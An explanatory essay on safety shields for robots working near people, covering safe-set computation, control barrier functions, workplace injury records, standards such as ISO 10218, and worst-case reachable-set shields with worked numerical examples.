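# Shields for robots that work near people: guaranteed safety under uncertainty about human behaviour

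## What a shield is and what it guarantees

A shield, also called a safety filter, is a component of a robot's control software that checks each action before the robot takes it. If the shield can verify that the action is safe, the action goes through. If not, the shield blocks, replaces or corrects it. Engineers put shields around controllers they cannot fully vouch for, such as those learned by trial and error. They want a proof that certain accidents will not happen as long as certain assumptions hold, which testing alone cannot provide.

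A robot arm and a person share a workbench. The arm fetches parts from a rack, the person screws them together, and both reach into the same tray. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a *state* as a collection of variables that suffices to predict how the robot and its surroundings will behave. Here, the state at any moment includes the arm's joint angles and speeds and the position and velocity of the person's hands. An *action* is whatever the robot can set in each control cycle, such as the torque of its motors, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *nominal controller* is the policy that pursues the task, which here is getting parts to the person quickly.

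A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces in one model. It consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts without the transition probabilities and searches for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It searches by trial and error, so a robot at a workbench could hit a person's hand before learning to avoid it.

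Sensors also miss some of what matters. A camera can locate the person's hand, but it cannot measure whether the person means to reach into the tray or pick up the coffee cup beside it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case. The robot receives observations that depend on the state without fully revealing it, and it uses Bayes' rule to update a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe. Suppose the two intentions start out equally likely and the hand then drifts left, which has probability 0.6 if the person wants the tray and 0.2 if they want the cup. The belief in the tray rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) uses the same kind of update to let a simulated car estimate which lane a human driver is heading for.

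The *unsafe set* contains the states that must never occur. At the workbench, these are the states in which the arm touches the person while moving.

### From a safety requirement to a safe set

Designers often write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "Never collide" becomes G ¬(moving ∧ touching), where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". This is a *safety property*: if a run of the robot violates it, the violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo it. "The arm eventually delivers the part" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of idling proves it false. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, and the crudest way to satisfy one is to do nothing. A robot that never moves will not run into anything, as Hsu and colleagues remark, but it also does no useful work.

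The designers then need a model of the robot and the person, which only has to cover what affects safety. In a toy version that illustrates the computation, the arm moves along a line towards the person's hand at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per time step, and its speed can change by at most 1 from one step to the next. The hand may come 0 or 1 cell closer during each step. A state consists of a distance in cells and a speed, and it is unsafe if the distance is zero while the arm is moving.

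Some other states are not yet unsafe, but the arm can no longer guarantee that it will avoid an unsafe one. For example, at speed 2 and a distance of two cells, the arm can slow only to speed 1. It still advances one cell, and if the hand also advances one, they meet while the arm is moving. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for finding all such states, which is a backward search. The search starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which, whatever the robot does, some possible move by the surroundings leads into the set. It repeats this step until it finds no new states, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the model. In the toy example, the first pass adds speed 2 at distances of one and two cells and speed 3 at distances of one to three. The second pass adds speed 3 at four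 and five cells, and the third adds nothing.

The remaining states form the *safe set*. At speed 0 any distance is safe, while the arm needs a distance of at least one cell at speed 1, three cells at speed 2 and six at speed 3. From every state in this set, the robot has some action that keeps it in the set, whatever the person does within the limits of the model. Control engineers call any set with this property controlled-invariant. Game theorists call the safe set the winning region, because the computation can be treated as a game between the robot and its surroundings. A *safe policy* always picks an action that keeps the robot in the safe set. Braking is a safe policy in the toy example.

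Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for computing the largest safe set on a grid at six continuous variables, because memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of variables. The state of an arm with seven joints has fourteen, an angle and a speed for each joint, without counting the person. Most shields therefore use a smaller safe set. Others don't represent the set explicitly, but verify during operation that a way to stop (a failsafe trajectory) will still exist after the proposed action. A small safe set makes a shield *conservative*, so it blocks many actions that would have done no harm, while a *permissive* shield blocks few such actions.

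### The shielding rule

Write Ω for the safe set and π for the safe policy. In state x the nominal controller proposes an action u, and the shield applies this rule:

- if every next state that the model allows after u lies in Ω, carry out u;
- otherwise, carry out π(x).

At a distance of six cells and speed 2, holding the speed leads at worst to a distance of three cells at speed 2. That state is in Ω, so the shield allows the proposed action. Accelerating could lead to a distance of two cells at speed 3, which is outside Ω, so the shield brakes instead.

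The rule is useful because, as Hu and colleagues state, it keeps the robot in Ω for any nominal controller. Suppose the present state is in Ω. If the proposed action u passes the test, the next state is in Ω, because that is what the test checks. If u fails, π takes over and keeps the next state in Ω by construction. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The argument does not depend on how u was chosen, so the nominal controller may be a well-tested planner, a neural network that nobody can interpret, or a learning algorithm that initially picks actions at random. The guarantee holds during learning as well as afterwards.

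The robot must start in Ω, a condition that *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly. The paper also requires that the check never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one.

Hsu and colleagues also conclude that if Ω is the largest possible safe set, the shield removes only actions that any safe controller would have to avoid. The best controller behind such a shield therefore performs as well as the best controller designed for task and safety together, and separate teams could work on the task and on safety. An actual shield may fall short of this ideal to the extent that its safe set is smaller than the largest possible one.

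The guarantee described so far is absolute, since it covers everything the model allows, however improbable. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields with a probabilistic guarantee. These allow an action if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps afterwards is at most a threshold ε. The limit on steps matters because even a small risk, repeated indefinitely, makes reaching an unsafe state nearly certain. A variant, the delta-shield, compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available.

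This definition allows risk to build up over repeated actions, as an example in the same review shows. Suppose ε is 0.1 and every step offers a harmless action A and an action B that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The shield will allow B at every step, because the robot could always choose A from then on. A robot that takes B four times in a row therefore runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such schemes are hard to compute and forbid actions because of past risks that caused no harm. The objection seems weaker for a robot arm near a person at a workbench than for a delivery drone, because the person would want the shield to stop the arm from taking such risks repeatedly.

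### Masking, replacement and projection

Replacing a rejected action with the safe policy's choice is one of several ways a shield can intervene. Krasowski and colleagues sort shields for reinforcement learning into action masking, action replacement and action projection.

With masking, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses, and the controller picks one of them. Several standard learning algorithms accept this list as an extra input. Masking can be awkward to add to algorithms that don't.

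This kind of shield replaces an action after the controller has chosen it, so it can be added to a finished controller without changing it. The substitute may be drawn at random from the safe actions or come from a fixed failsafe controller. Only the failsafe controller is feasible when there is no time to work out all the safe actions. During learning, the reward after a replacement belongs to an action the algorithm did not choose, so Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting it to the substitute.

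Projection carries out the safe action closest to the proposed one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for speeds and torques but may not exist for discrete options. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement, despite its simplicity, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Neither task involved a person, so the ranking may not carry over to a robot that shares a workbench with someone.

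Projection has one attraction there. A shield that switches between the nominal controller and the safe policy can make a robot jerk back and forth whenever the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, a problem that Hsu and colleagues call chatter. The usual tool for a smoother correction is the *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state with two properties. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set, and in each of those states the robot has some action for which

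dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. If the robot keeps to it, h(t) stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative, so the robot never leaves the safe set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, allow a more general right-hand side, in which any strictly increasing function of h that vanishes at zero may stand in for α·h. The linear form is the one in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on building controllers out of parts.

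In each control cycle, the shield then solves a small optimisation problem. It picks the action u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² among all actions that satisfy the condition, where u_nom is the nominal controller's proposal. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the shield leaves it unchanged. For machines whose rate of motion depends linearly on the control inputs, and whose inputs have simple limits, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time.

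Suppose the designers want 20 centimetres of clearance between the arm and the person's hand, and the arm can change its speed at once. Let h be the distance minus 0.2 metres, and let α be 2 per second. With the hand at rest 0.7 metres away, h is 0.5 metres and the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. If the nominal controller commands 0.6 metres per second at that distance, the shield reduces the speed to 0.2, whereas a switching shield might have stopped the arm. If the hand is also moving towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second or faster, because the condition limits how fast the gap closes.

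If an arm cannot retreat that fast, it cannot meet the condition, and h is not a control barrier function for this arm and this person. Finding an h that qualifies is the hard part. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no universal method, and the functions that do qualify often define a safe set smaller than the largest possible one.

### Where shields came from, and what the guarantee is relative to

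Bloem and others first proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to outside inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; in print 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

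Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on two grid worlds, a car that learns to drive round a block, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield prevented violations without changing the learner's performance. These results are encouraging for learning, but they provide little evidence about how shields work around people. The closest thing to a person in the tests was an opponent that circles the middle of one grid world, and the designers gave the shield a precise model of that environment.

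In the game between robot and surroundings, Alshiekh and colleagues score a run as a win for the robot if the surroundings do something the model rules out, on the grounds that the shield only needs to work correctly in environments that fit the model. This is reasonable, since nobody can plan against arbitrary events, but it means the proof no longer applies once a person moves in a way the designers excluded. In the toy workbench, a distance of three cells at speed 2 is inside the safe set. But if the hand moves two cells closer in one step where the model allowed one, a shield working as designed still lets the arm hit the hand while moving, because the arm brakes to speed 1 and advances one more cell.

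A shield's guarantees "are always relative to the world model", which Könighofer and colleagues list as a key insight of their review in the November 2025 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. A shield can keep a robot out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Hsu and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the common objection that formal guarantees promise absolute safety, which is impossible. They say that a guarantee sets out the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure. That seems the right way to read such a proof, and it means that most of the argument has to be about the conditions.

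Extra caution makes a robot less effective, so widening the model until it covers everything doesn't solve the problem. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. A shield that tolerates no risk sends the drone the long way round a building, and the drone earns a lower reward than it does under shields that tolerate a risk of 3% or 5%. Caution also restricts the arm on the toy workbench. At top speed, the arm needs six cells of distance under the earlier assumptions, eight if the hand can move two cells per step, and four if the designers assume that the hand stays still.

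Engineers can fill in the arm's part of the model from data sheets and measurements, but they have to make assumptions about the person. Some shields rely only on the physical limits of the human body. Others rely on a probability distribution over what people do, on the assumption that the person will also act to avoid an accident, or on what the robot has inferred about this particular person since the encounter began.

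## Why robots working near people are a leading case for guaranteed safety

Designers could spend the time it takes to model the person on testing instead. The argument for modelling the person anyway gives five reasons. A collision can permanently injure someone. The robot does not control the person. People differ from one another and change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. A robot that learns by trial and error will try unsafe actions. Testing alone cannot show that injuries are as rare as they need to be. The last reason is the strongest, and some of the others are weaker than they look.

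### Harm, people and learning

Most mistakes at a workbench are easy to fix. If the arm drops a part, it can fetch another, but a collision may permanently injure someone. Designers of learning robots can express this difference as a penalty, but enough extra output can outweigh a penalty. If a delivered part earns 1 point and a collision loses 100, an algorithm that maximises points will accept one more collision whenever that brings more than a hundred extra parts. A shield with an absolute guarantee rules the collision out, however many fewer parts the robot delivers.

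*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 robot-related claims in the state insurer's files. In 917 of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. But the six claims from workers who could never return to any job made up 49% of the total cost of $8.3 million. Moving robots did not cause all of this harm, since falls, slips and trips accounted for some of the most expensive claims.

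Even a light robot arm can do serious damage if it holds a tool. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center staged collisions with an arm holding sharp tools such as screwdrivers and knives. The targets were mostly materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. When the arm ran without collision detection, the tools went deep into the soft tissue.

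The second step is that the robot does not control the person. Designers decide what the arm does in every control cycle, but the person beside it moves according to their own plans. A movement that was safe when the arm started may not be safe half a second later, so something has to check the arm's actions while it moves. This is a reason to use a shield, but the shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about the person, which makes it harder to give than a guarantee for a hot-water tank.

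An assumption that fits one person may also fail for the next. Of the 158 claims that Suresh and colleagues assigned to the service sector, 98 came from agency workers in manufacturing plants. They note that temporary workers often know the workplace less well and lack safety training. The count does not show that these workers faced a higher risk, since that would require knowing how many there were, but it does show that the people near a robot are not always those who trained with it. People also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. Someone who has seen its arm stop many times may reach in front of it sooner than they did in their first week.

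The step about learning applies to fewer robots. Robots that explore near people without a shield collide often, as the experiments in the next section show. But designers can avoid this exploration by training a policy in simulation and freezing it before they bring the robot to the bench. They still cannot tell from the neural network's weights how it will respond to an unfamiliar situation, so they have to rely on tests.

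### What testing can establish

Suppose that each encounter between the robot and a person causes an injury with the same unknown probability p, independently of all the others. The probability of n encounters without an injury is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large enough to push this below 5%, a clean record would be an unlikely piece of luck, so a tester with a clean record can rule out such values with 95% confidence. The bound is the value of p that solves

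(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Three hundred encounters without an injury therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million encounters without an injury.

At 500 encounters per shift and 250 shifts a year, a workstation has 125,000 encounters a year. Even an injury rate of one in a million encounters would mean about one injury every eight years at that workstation, and about one a month in a factory with a hundred such workstations. A single arm would take 24 years to collect the three million encounters. If one injury occurred during the test, the tester would need about 4.7 million encounters to support the same bound.

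A hundred arms could collect three million encounters in 60 shifts, so a manufacturer with a large fleet could eventually get the evidence, but the workers on those shifts would be the test subjects. The evidence would also apply only to the software that the arms ran at the time. After an update that changes how they move, the tester would have to start again or argue that the old encounters still count. The assumption that encounters are independent is also doubtful, because three million encounters with the same twenty people are weak evidence about anyone else. Testers could learn faster by counting near misses, which are more common than injuries, but they would have to know how many near misses occur per injury for this particular robot.

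The same arithmetic applies to the assumptions behind a guarantee. If a shield assumes that no hand moves faster than a certain speed, the evidence for that assumption comes from a finite sample. Three million recorded reaches without a faster one would put the rate of exceptions below one in a million, with 95% confidence. But researchers can record people without exposing them to an untested robot, nobody gets hurt when a recording breaks the assumption, and the recordings remain useful after the robot's software changes. They are less useful if people move differently beside a robot. Even so, the best reason to want a proof seems to be that it shifts much of the need for evidence from the controller, which changes with every update, to the way people move, which changes more slowly.

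### The injury record

Official records show what kind of robot hurt people and what those people were doing, but they cannot be used to calculate rates of this kind because they do not include the number of encounters.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of deaths at work. In 32 of them, the robot hit or caught the worker while moving under its own power. Each period of about five years had between seven and nine deaths, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. For non-fatal accidents, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 involving robots in the severe injury reports of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

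| Source | What it counts | Total | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Deaths, US, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Severe accidents, US, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims, Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) |

Mobile robots account for 17% of the deaths and 30% of the severe accidents. The severe accidents are more recent, which may explain the difference, but they are also a different kind of event, so the two figures do not establish a trend. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues conclude that collision avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities. A shield that represents the person as a single point on the floor would not do this at a workbench.

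Suresh and colleagues classify 815 of the Ohio claims, or 76%, as involving collaboration between worker and robot. Many of those workers were probably using ordinary industrial robots, so the figure does not show that arms designed to work beside people cause most injuries. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each accident, and they counted work such as assembly, welding and material handling as collaborative. The claims also go back to 2001, while the paper dates the first safety standards for collaborative arms to 2012.

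All these counts are probably too low. Layne found his cases by searching short descriptions for words such as "robot", and the Ohio insurer does not cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that in South Korea, too, most robot accidents that injured operators happened in manufacturing (355 of 369 between 2009 and 2019).

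Humanoid robots hardly appear in the record yet. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* mentions one that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers, who have an interest in saying so, told the newspaper that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. But the machines are only starting to enter factories and warehouses, and by the 3/n rule, a clean record over few encounters is compatible with a high injury rate.

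### Standards and law

Robots near people are also a convenient case for proofs, because engineers have already agreed on what counts as safe and expressed much of it in numbers. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the space around the arm. ISO published the current editions of both parts in February 2025. Part 2 now includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate supplement, the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066.

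Two protective modes matter most for shields. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it, so the requirement is a distance. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person as long as force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the body part it touches.

A simplified calculation shows how directly a distance requirement becomes a formula. Suppose a person can walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and it travels 0.2 metres in that time. The person covers 0.64 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, so the arm must begin to stop while they are still at least 0.84 metres apart. In the temporal logic of the previous section, the requirement is

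G (distance < 0.84 m → stop),

where the arrow means "implies" and *stop* is true whenever the controller is commanding a stop. A designer can give this formula to a shield almost unchanged. "Do not startle the person" would be much harder to translate. The formula does not cover everything that the standards ask for, though. Suresh and colleagues point out that many of them require a thorough risk assessment of the workplace, and somebody has to walk round the actual cell to do that.

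ISO standards are voluntary, but the law sets binding requirements for machines. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Machines that use AI for safety, for example in a vision system that detects people, could have fallen under the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a recent amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, has made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for these machines since 27 July 2026. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation through a further legal act.

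The amendment concerns AI that performs a safety function, which may give manufacturers a reason to use shields. If a conventionally programmed shield protects people from a learned controller, the shield arguably performs the safety function rather than the controller. A learned person detector that feeds the shield would still count as AI that performs a safety function. It is uncertain which components regulators will include until the Commission has written the requirements.

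### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a conventional robot arm makes it safe, because its brakes engage and hold it in place, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. Mint reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a safety engineer told the newspaper that such a robot can crush a person when it falls.

Existing standards were not written for such machines. A group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume fixed or statically stable systems. According to a proposal for a new standard posted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for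 Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that work on safety standards lags behind the technology.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) quoted Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, as saying that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish around May 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid that helps in a private home.

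Manufacturers are designing their own safe states. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics has a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80-kilogram model tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. Other companies avoid the balance problem by putting the robot's upper body on a heavy wheeled base.

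Kneeling takes time and floor space, and the motors have to keep working until it is complete. So before each step, something has to check that the robot could still get down safely from where the step will leave it, without landing on anyone. A shield makes this check when it verifies a failsafe trajectory. An emergency switch that cuts the power to a balancing robot may itself cause an accident.

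### The case for fences, light curtains and lockout

Factories protected people from robots long before anyone proposed shields. A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach. A light curtain puts a row of light beams across an opening and stops the machine when something interrupts a beam. Certified stop functions stop the robot using hardware and software that an independent body has checked for reliability. The great advantage of these devices over most shields is that they need almost no model of human behaviour. The designer of a light curtain has to know how fast a person can get from the curtain to the robot, but not what the person intends or how they will move their hands.

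The injury record supports this case more than advocates of shields might like. An early OSHA directive, citing studies from Sweden and Japan, noted that many robot accidents happen during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair, when a worker may be within reach of a robot that still has power. OSHA's older manual chapter adds setup to the list. In Layne's more recent census, the descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths mention maintenance. Where they include the task, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

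A motion shield may be of little use at such moments. The technician may have switched it off to move the arm by hand, and someone cleaning a sensor is also blocking its view. The standard protection is lockout, in which the worker shuts off the power and locks the switch before going in. In a 1984 death that Layne describes, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without doing this, and the arm struck the worker. OSHA's *Robotics* adds that the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. OSHA slides describe another accident in which a robot finished an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. Barriers can evidently create places where a robot can trap someone, but lockout would have prevented the 1984 death.

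Layne concludes that guarded cells, together with complete power shutdown and lockout, are the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots. Consistent with this, claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards contributed, but they cannot show it without figures on exposure. At least 202 of the 1,076 claims involved a robot that had no power at the time, and 222 came from overexertion and similar strain, such as lifting parts. A shield that checks the robot's movements would have prevented few of those injuries.

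This record is biased, however, because the deaths Layne counted mostly involved traditional industrial robots, which usually work behind fences. If a fence keeps people away during normal operation, most of the remaining accidents will happen when somebody goes behind it. The high share of maintenance accidents is therefore partly a sign that fences work, and we can't use it to estimate how many accidents normal operation would cause without them.

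A shared workbench is meant to let a person and a robot work without a fence between them. A light curtain in front of the shared tray would stop the arm every time the person did their job. A fixed zone also has to enclose every place the robot might go. That area is small for a welding robot that repeats one programmed path. But a robot that chooses its own movements could use its whole reach, and a mobile robot carries the hazard around the building. Agility's humanoids in a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint. The cage protects people but gives up the main advantage of a machine designed for human surroundings.

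Another alternative to shields is to build robots that can do little harm. The company Cobot makes wheeled robots that move at walking speed and have a weak grip. Its chief executive told Mint that they do not need to put much energy into the space around them. This works for pushing carts through a hospital, but less well for jobs that involve speed, heavy loads or sharp tools.

Conventional safeguards and shields also overlap. A certified scanner that slows a robotic vehicle when someone comes near fits the definition of a shield, because it checks the vehicle's motion and overrides it, using a very simple model of the person. More elaborate shields try to leave the robot more freedom by assuming more about where the person can go and what they will do. They are intended for use while the robot is running, so a worker who climbs in to clear a jam should still lock out the power first.

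## Guarding against every movement a person could make

The strictest shields need few assumptions about a person beyond those a light curtain needs. Their designers assume that no part of the body moves faster than a fixed speed, and that the sensors locate each part to within a known error. Within these limits the person may do anything, including lunging at the robot. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has done the most to develop this approach. The group's shields let a robot arm keep working while a person is within its reach, where a light curtain would already have stopped it.

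In *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* (2017), Pereira and Althoff argued for guarding against every movement a person could make. Other researchers had predicted the most likely movement, or a probability distribution over movements. Such predictions can fail when somebody touches something sharp and pulls back, or grabs an object that is toppling over. At those moments the hand moves fast, and the person is probably not watching the robot. Pereira and Althoff therefore predict both the person's most likely movement and every movement the person could make. The robot plans its route around the first prediction, and before each short stretch it uses the second to check that it could still stop in time. If the person does not move as expected, the robot may be delayed, but it remains safe.

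To find out how fast arms can move, the researchers recorded 38 people aged 18 to 49 punching and moving their arms between set positions as fast as they could. The guarantee they claim holds only if every human movement stays within the model.

### Where the person and the arm could be

The *reachable set* of a hand contains every position it could have within a given time. Suppose the sensors place the hand at y with an error of at most δ, and the hand moves no faster than v. After t seconds it must lie in a ball around y with the radius

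δ + v·t.

The shield has to cover the time until the arm would be at rest, so t is the braking time plus any delay in the system. *SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool that computes these sets for a whole body. In its experiments, the sensor error δ was 4 millimetres, v was 2 metres per second and the delay was 10 milliseconds. The arm took 0.187 seconds to brake on average, which gives the ball a radius of 0.40 metres. At the longest braking time, 0.528 seconds, the radius grows to 1.08 metres. Sensor error adds only 4 millimetres to each radius, so faster braking would give the arm far more freedom than better cameras would.

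To protect the whole body, SaRA divides it into 14 parts and encloses most of them in *capsules*. A capsule contains all points within a certain distance of a line segment, so it looks like a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. For the forearm, the segment runs from the elbow to the wrist. To cover every position the forearm could reach, SaRA increases the capsule's radius by δ + v·t. It also encloses each robot link in a capsule that covers all the link's movement until the robot arm is at rest. Checking for a possible collision takes little computation, because two capsules overlap only if the shortest distance between their line segments is at most the sum of their radii.

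The space the tool marks as reachable, the person's *reachable occupancy*, is larger than the space the person could really reach. For example, it includes positions for which the elbow would have to bend the wrong way. The excess can cause the robot to stop needlessly, but it cannot hide a collision. SaRA reduces it by computing two further sets:

- One uses a limit on acceleration. A hand at rest that can accelerate at 50 metres per second squared gets about 6 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, whereas the speed limit alone would allow 10. This set needs the hand's current velocity, and for a hand at rest it is the smaller one only for the first 0.08 seconds. A torso accelerates more slowly, so the advantage lasts for 0.2 seconds.
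- The other uses the length of the limbs. A hand cannot get further from the shoulder than a fully stretched arm allows, which helps when the person is already reaching out.

The person must be inside all three sets, so the arm's movement is safe if it avoids any one of them. Computing the sets and testing them against the robot took 22 microseconds on average and at most 98. Robot controllers typically work in cycles of 500 to 4,000 microseconds, so one computer could track several people.

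All this depends on bounds that somebody has to supply. Users of *SARA shield*, TUMcps' code for its complete shield, must enter the largest sensor error and delay, the top speed of each body part and a margin for how far the arm may stray from its planned path. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) points out that the distances in ISO 10218-2 are lower bounds, which engineers still have to enlarge to suit their sensors and their own risk analysis.

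The sensors may also miss someone altogether. Schepp and colleagues left blocked views for future work, but they mention a strict solution from research on mobile robots and vehicles, which is to treat every area the robot cannot see as if somebody were about to emerge from it at top speed. This is consistent with guarding against every possible movement, but it would slow a robot down considerably in a cluttered workshop.

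### One more step and a way to stop

The shield repeats four operations in every control cycle:

1. Read the current positions of the person's joints.
2. Plan one more step towards the goal, followed by a full stop. The stop is the *failsafe trajectory*.
3. Compute everywhere the person and the arm could be until the arm is at rest.
4. If the two regions never overlap, carry out the step and keep its failsafe trajectory in reserve. If they do, follow the failsafe trajectory from the last successful check.

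This is speed and separation monitoring written as an algorithm. The shield recalculates the required distance in each cycle from the arm's actual speed and direction, instead of using a constant.

The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so the failsafe trajectory changes only its speed. Braking this way takes less computing than planning a new path around the person, and it keeps the arm on its controller's intended path. However, the shield doesn't steer the arm around a person, so the nominal controller has to find a way around if the arm should keep moving instead of waiting for them to leave.

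The algorithm looks only a fraction of a second ahead, but its guarantee has no time limit. The proof shows by induction that at the start of every cycle the arm has a failsafe trajectory that brings it to rest before anyone can reach it.

The arm starts at rest, and its failsafe trajectory is to stay there. Suppose the claim holds at the start of some cycle. If the check succeeds, the arm takes the step, and the stop that the shield verified along with it becomes the new failsafe trajectory. If the check fails, the arm follows the old failsafe trajectory, which is still safe because the earlier check covered every movement the person could have made in the meantime. Either way, the claim holds at the start of the next cycle, and so for all later cycles.

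The shield therefore does not have to compute the full safe set. In the game between the robot and its surroundings, the person is modelled as an opponent who always makes the worst move the speed limit allows.

### A lunge in numbers

Suppose the gap between a hand and the arm is 0.90 metres. The hand can move at up to 2 metres per second, and the arm is approaching at 1 metre per second. A step lasts 0.1 seconds. Braking takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the arm travels 0.10 metres, and the measured gap may be wrong by 0.05 metres. The shield compares the gap with the total distance the hand and the arm could cover before the arm stops.

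| | One more step, then stop | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the arm is at rest | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Distance the hand could cover | 0.60 m | 0.40 m |
| Distance the arm covers | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Measurement error | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Gap needed | 0.85 m | 0.55 m |

When the gap between the person's hand and the robot arm is 0.90 metres, the shield allows the step. During the step, the person lunges. The hand covers 0.20 metres and the robot arm 0.10, which reduces the gap to 0.60 metres. Another step would need 0.85 metres, so the shield blocks it and the robot arm brakes. Stopping immediately needs 0.55 metres, so there is enough room.

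The first check had already allowed for this lunge, so if the gap had been exactly 0.85 metres at the start, the lunge would have left exactly 0.55. If the hand keeps coming at full speed, the arm stops with 0.10 metres to spare, or 0.05 if the measurement was off by the full error. The hand hits the arm a moment later, after the arm has stopped moving.

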